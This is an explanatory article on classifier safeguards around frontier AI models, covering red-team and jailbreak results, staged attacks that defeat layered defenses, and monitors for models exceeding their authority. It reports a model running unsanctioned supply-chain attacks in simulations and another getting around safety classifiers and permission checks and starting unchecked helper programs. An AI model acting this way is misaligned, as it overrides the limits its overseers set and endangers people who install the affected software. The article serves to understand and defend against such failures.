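Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, on September 1, 2026. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos 5.1 directly, with fewer restrictions on biology and, later, cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for both models, describes a two-stage cyber safeguard on Fable 5.1 modeled on Constitutional Classifiers. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, trained as a classifier, which contributes to the decision to block. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request instead.

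Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the difference in their performance on cyber tasks comes entirely from the safeguards. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts in a test based on flaws in Firefox. In Fable 5.1, the classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so it performs nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. But these tests pose cyber tasks openly, so they measure how well the classifiers recognize undisguised requests.

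Outside testers also attacked Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours on it and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions its testers obtained an exploit by combining material from Fable 5.1 with work by a less capable model. Another contractor, 10a Labs, got nothing usable from more than 6,700 prompts. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful information for two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. Anthropic says breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

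According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, Fable 5.1 also uses a biology classifier that can decline a request or reroute it to a less capable model. For Fable 5.1's predecessor, Fable 5, the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the building of advanced AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

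According to an Anthropic figure reported in the newsletter Natural 20, Fable 5 fell back to an older model in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate could be far higher than the 0.05% in the weapons experiments, though that was measured over single exchanges rather than sessions, because whole subjects such as cybersecurity include a lot of legitimate work. A false alarm does less harm when the system falls back to another model, since the user still gets an answer. But developers who use Fable 5 through its API get a blocked response unless they set up a fallback themselves.

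Deployed systems also use safeguards other than classifiers, such as written safety instructions. On a set of plainly harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds such instructions. Neither test used the extra production safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra and tests without classifiers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how well the model itself resists jailbreaks, and lists classifiers as an additional safeguard in production. For biological misuse, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI's systems use a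 two-stage check, in which a fast classifier checks whether a text concerns biology and a second classifier, which needs more compute, runs only if it does.

Astra's other safeguards include a stricter refusal policy, trained into the model, that OpenAI can switch on for accounts that seem risky. OpenAI also runs a monitor that inspects the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its authority. OpenAI distinguishes this danger from misuse by people, and a classifier built to recognize malicious requests may not help when the model exceeds its authority without such a request.

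The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can switch off developers' cyber classifiers when it tests their models. In a report on an incident in its cyber testing, AISI says it does this to measure what the models can do, and that the public does not get them in this form. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. A result obtained with the classifiers off applies only to the generator, so the deployed system could fail much less often.

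The evidence for Google is older and less specific. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic and OpenAI guarded Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 with layered defenses, and that Google DeepMind had pledged to deploy similar ones soon. That pledge does not establish which current Gemini models rely on classifiers or for which harms.

### Reasons to keep classifiers as generators improve

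Astra itself refuses prompts about severe biological misuse more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, with a safety score of 0.998 compared with 0.943. But it scores lower for not refusing harmless biology prompts (0.978 compared with 0.989), and changing that balance in the generator requires more training. A developer can adjust a classifier's threshold, or retrain the classifier after a new jailbreak appears, without changing the generator. A probe is less independent because it reads one generator's activations, and it generally needs retraining when that generator changes.

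Generative models also don't improve on every measure with every release. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also scored below Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes much of that difference to answers about illegal drugs that discouraged their use but included practical details. A separate classifier can catch such answers if its rules cover that kind of harm.

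A company can serve groups with different needs by changing the classifiers around one model, which is simpler than training a separate generator for each group. Security researchers and attackers, for example, both look for flaws in software. Fable 5.1 allows anyone to search for flaws in source code but blocks the same work on compiled programs, which attackers more often have to rely on. Vetted defenders can apply for fewer restrictions. OpenAI gives approved organizations broader access to Astra for defensive work through its Daybreak program.

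Cost is a weaker objection to deploying classifiers than it used to be. Running a second large model over every conversation is expensive, but a probe that sends one exchange in 18 to a small classifier adds little cost.

A classifier also provides a second barrier. Suppose a generator gives harmful answers to 2% of attacks and a classifier misses 5% of harmful texts. If the failures are independent, the combined system fails on 0.1% of attacks. If every attack that works on the generator also gets past the classifier, the system still fails on 2%.

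### Where the protection ends

It is reasonable to hope that two barriers will fail independently when attackers don't know about the second, but an adaptive attacker looks for something that defeats both. In one test by McKenzie and colleagues, a staged attack succeeded in 71% of cases, while an earlier attack had succeeded in none. Multiplying the layers' failure rates is therefore justified only if someone has tested the layers together against an attacker who expects them.

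Classifiers also enforce a boundary that people chose between permitted and prohibited requests. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed them and found that its policy plainly permitted one request and that the other ten cases consisted of smaller requests that the policy also permits, so the classifiers had not necessarily made a mistake in any of them. OpenAI also warns that users can combine permissible steps across conversations, accounts and products. A company that reviews its logs may find a pattern that a check on one exchange would miss, but it can't see the whole pattern if the user does the decisive part with another company's model.

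A capable generator may sometimes work around its own safeguards. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases, together with others in which the model started helper programs without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. Such workarounds matter for testing because the attacker in most evaluations is a person or an outside program, not the model behind the filter.

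A classifier works only when people use the model through the system that runs the classifier. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the generator without the classifiers, even if the developer published those too. They then face only the refusals that the developer trained into the generator. The same is true of stolen weights. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts access to them.
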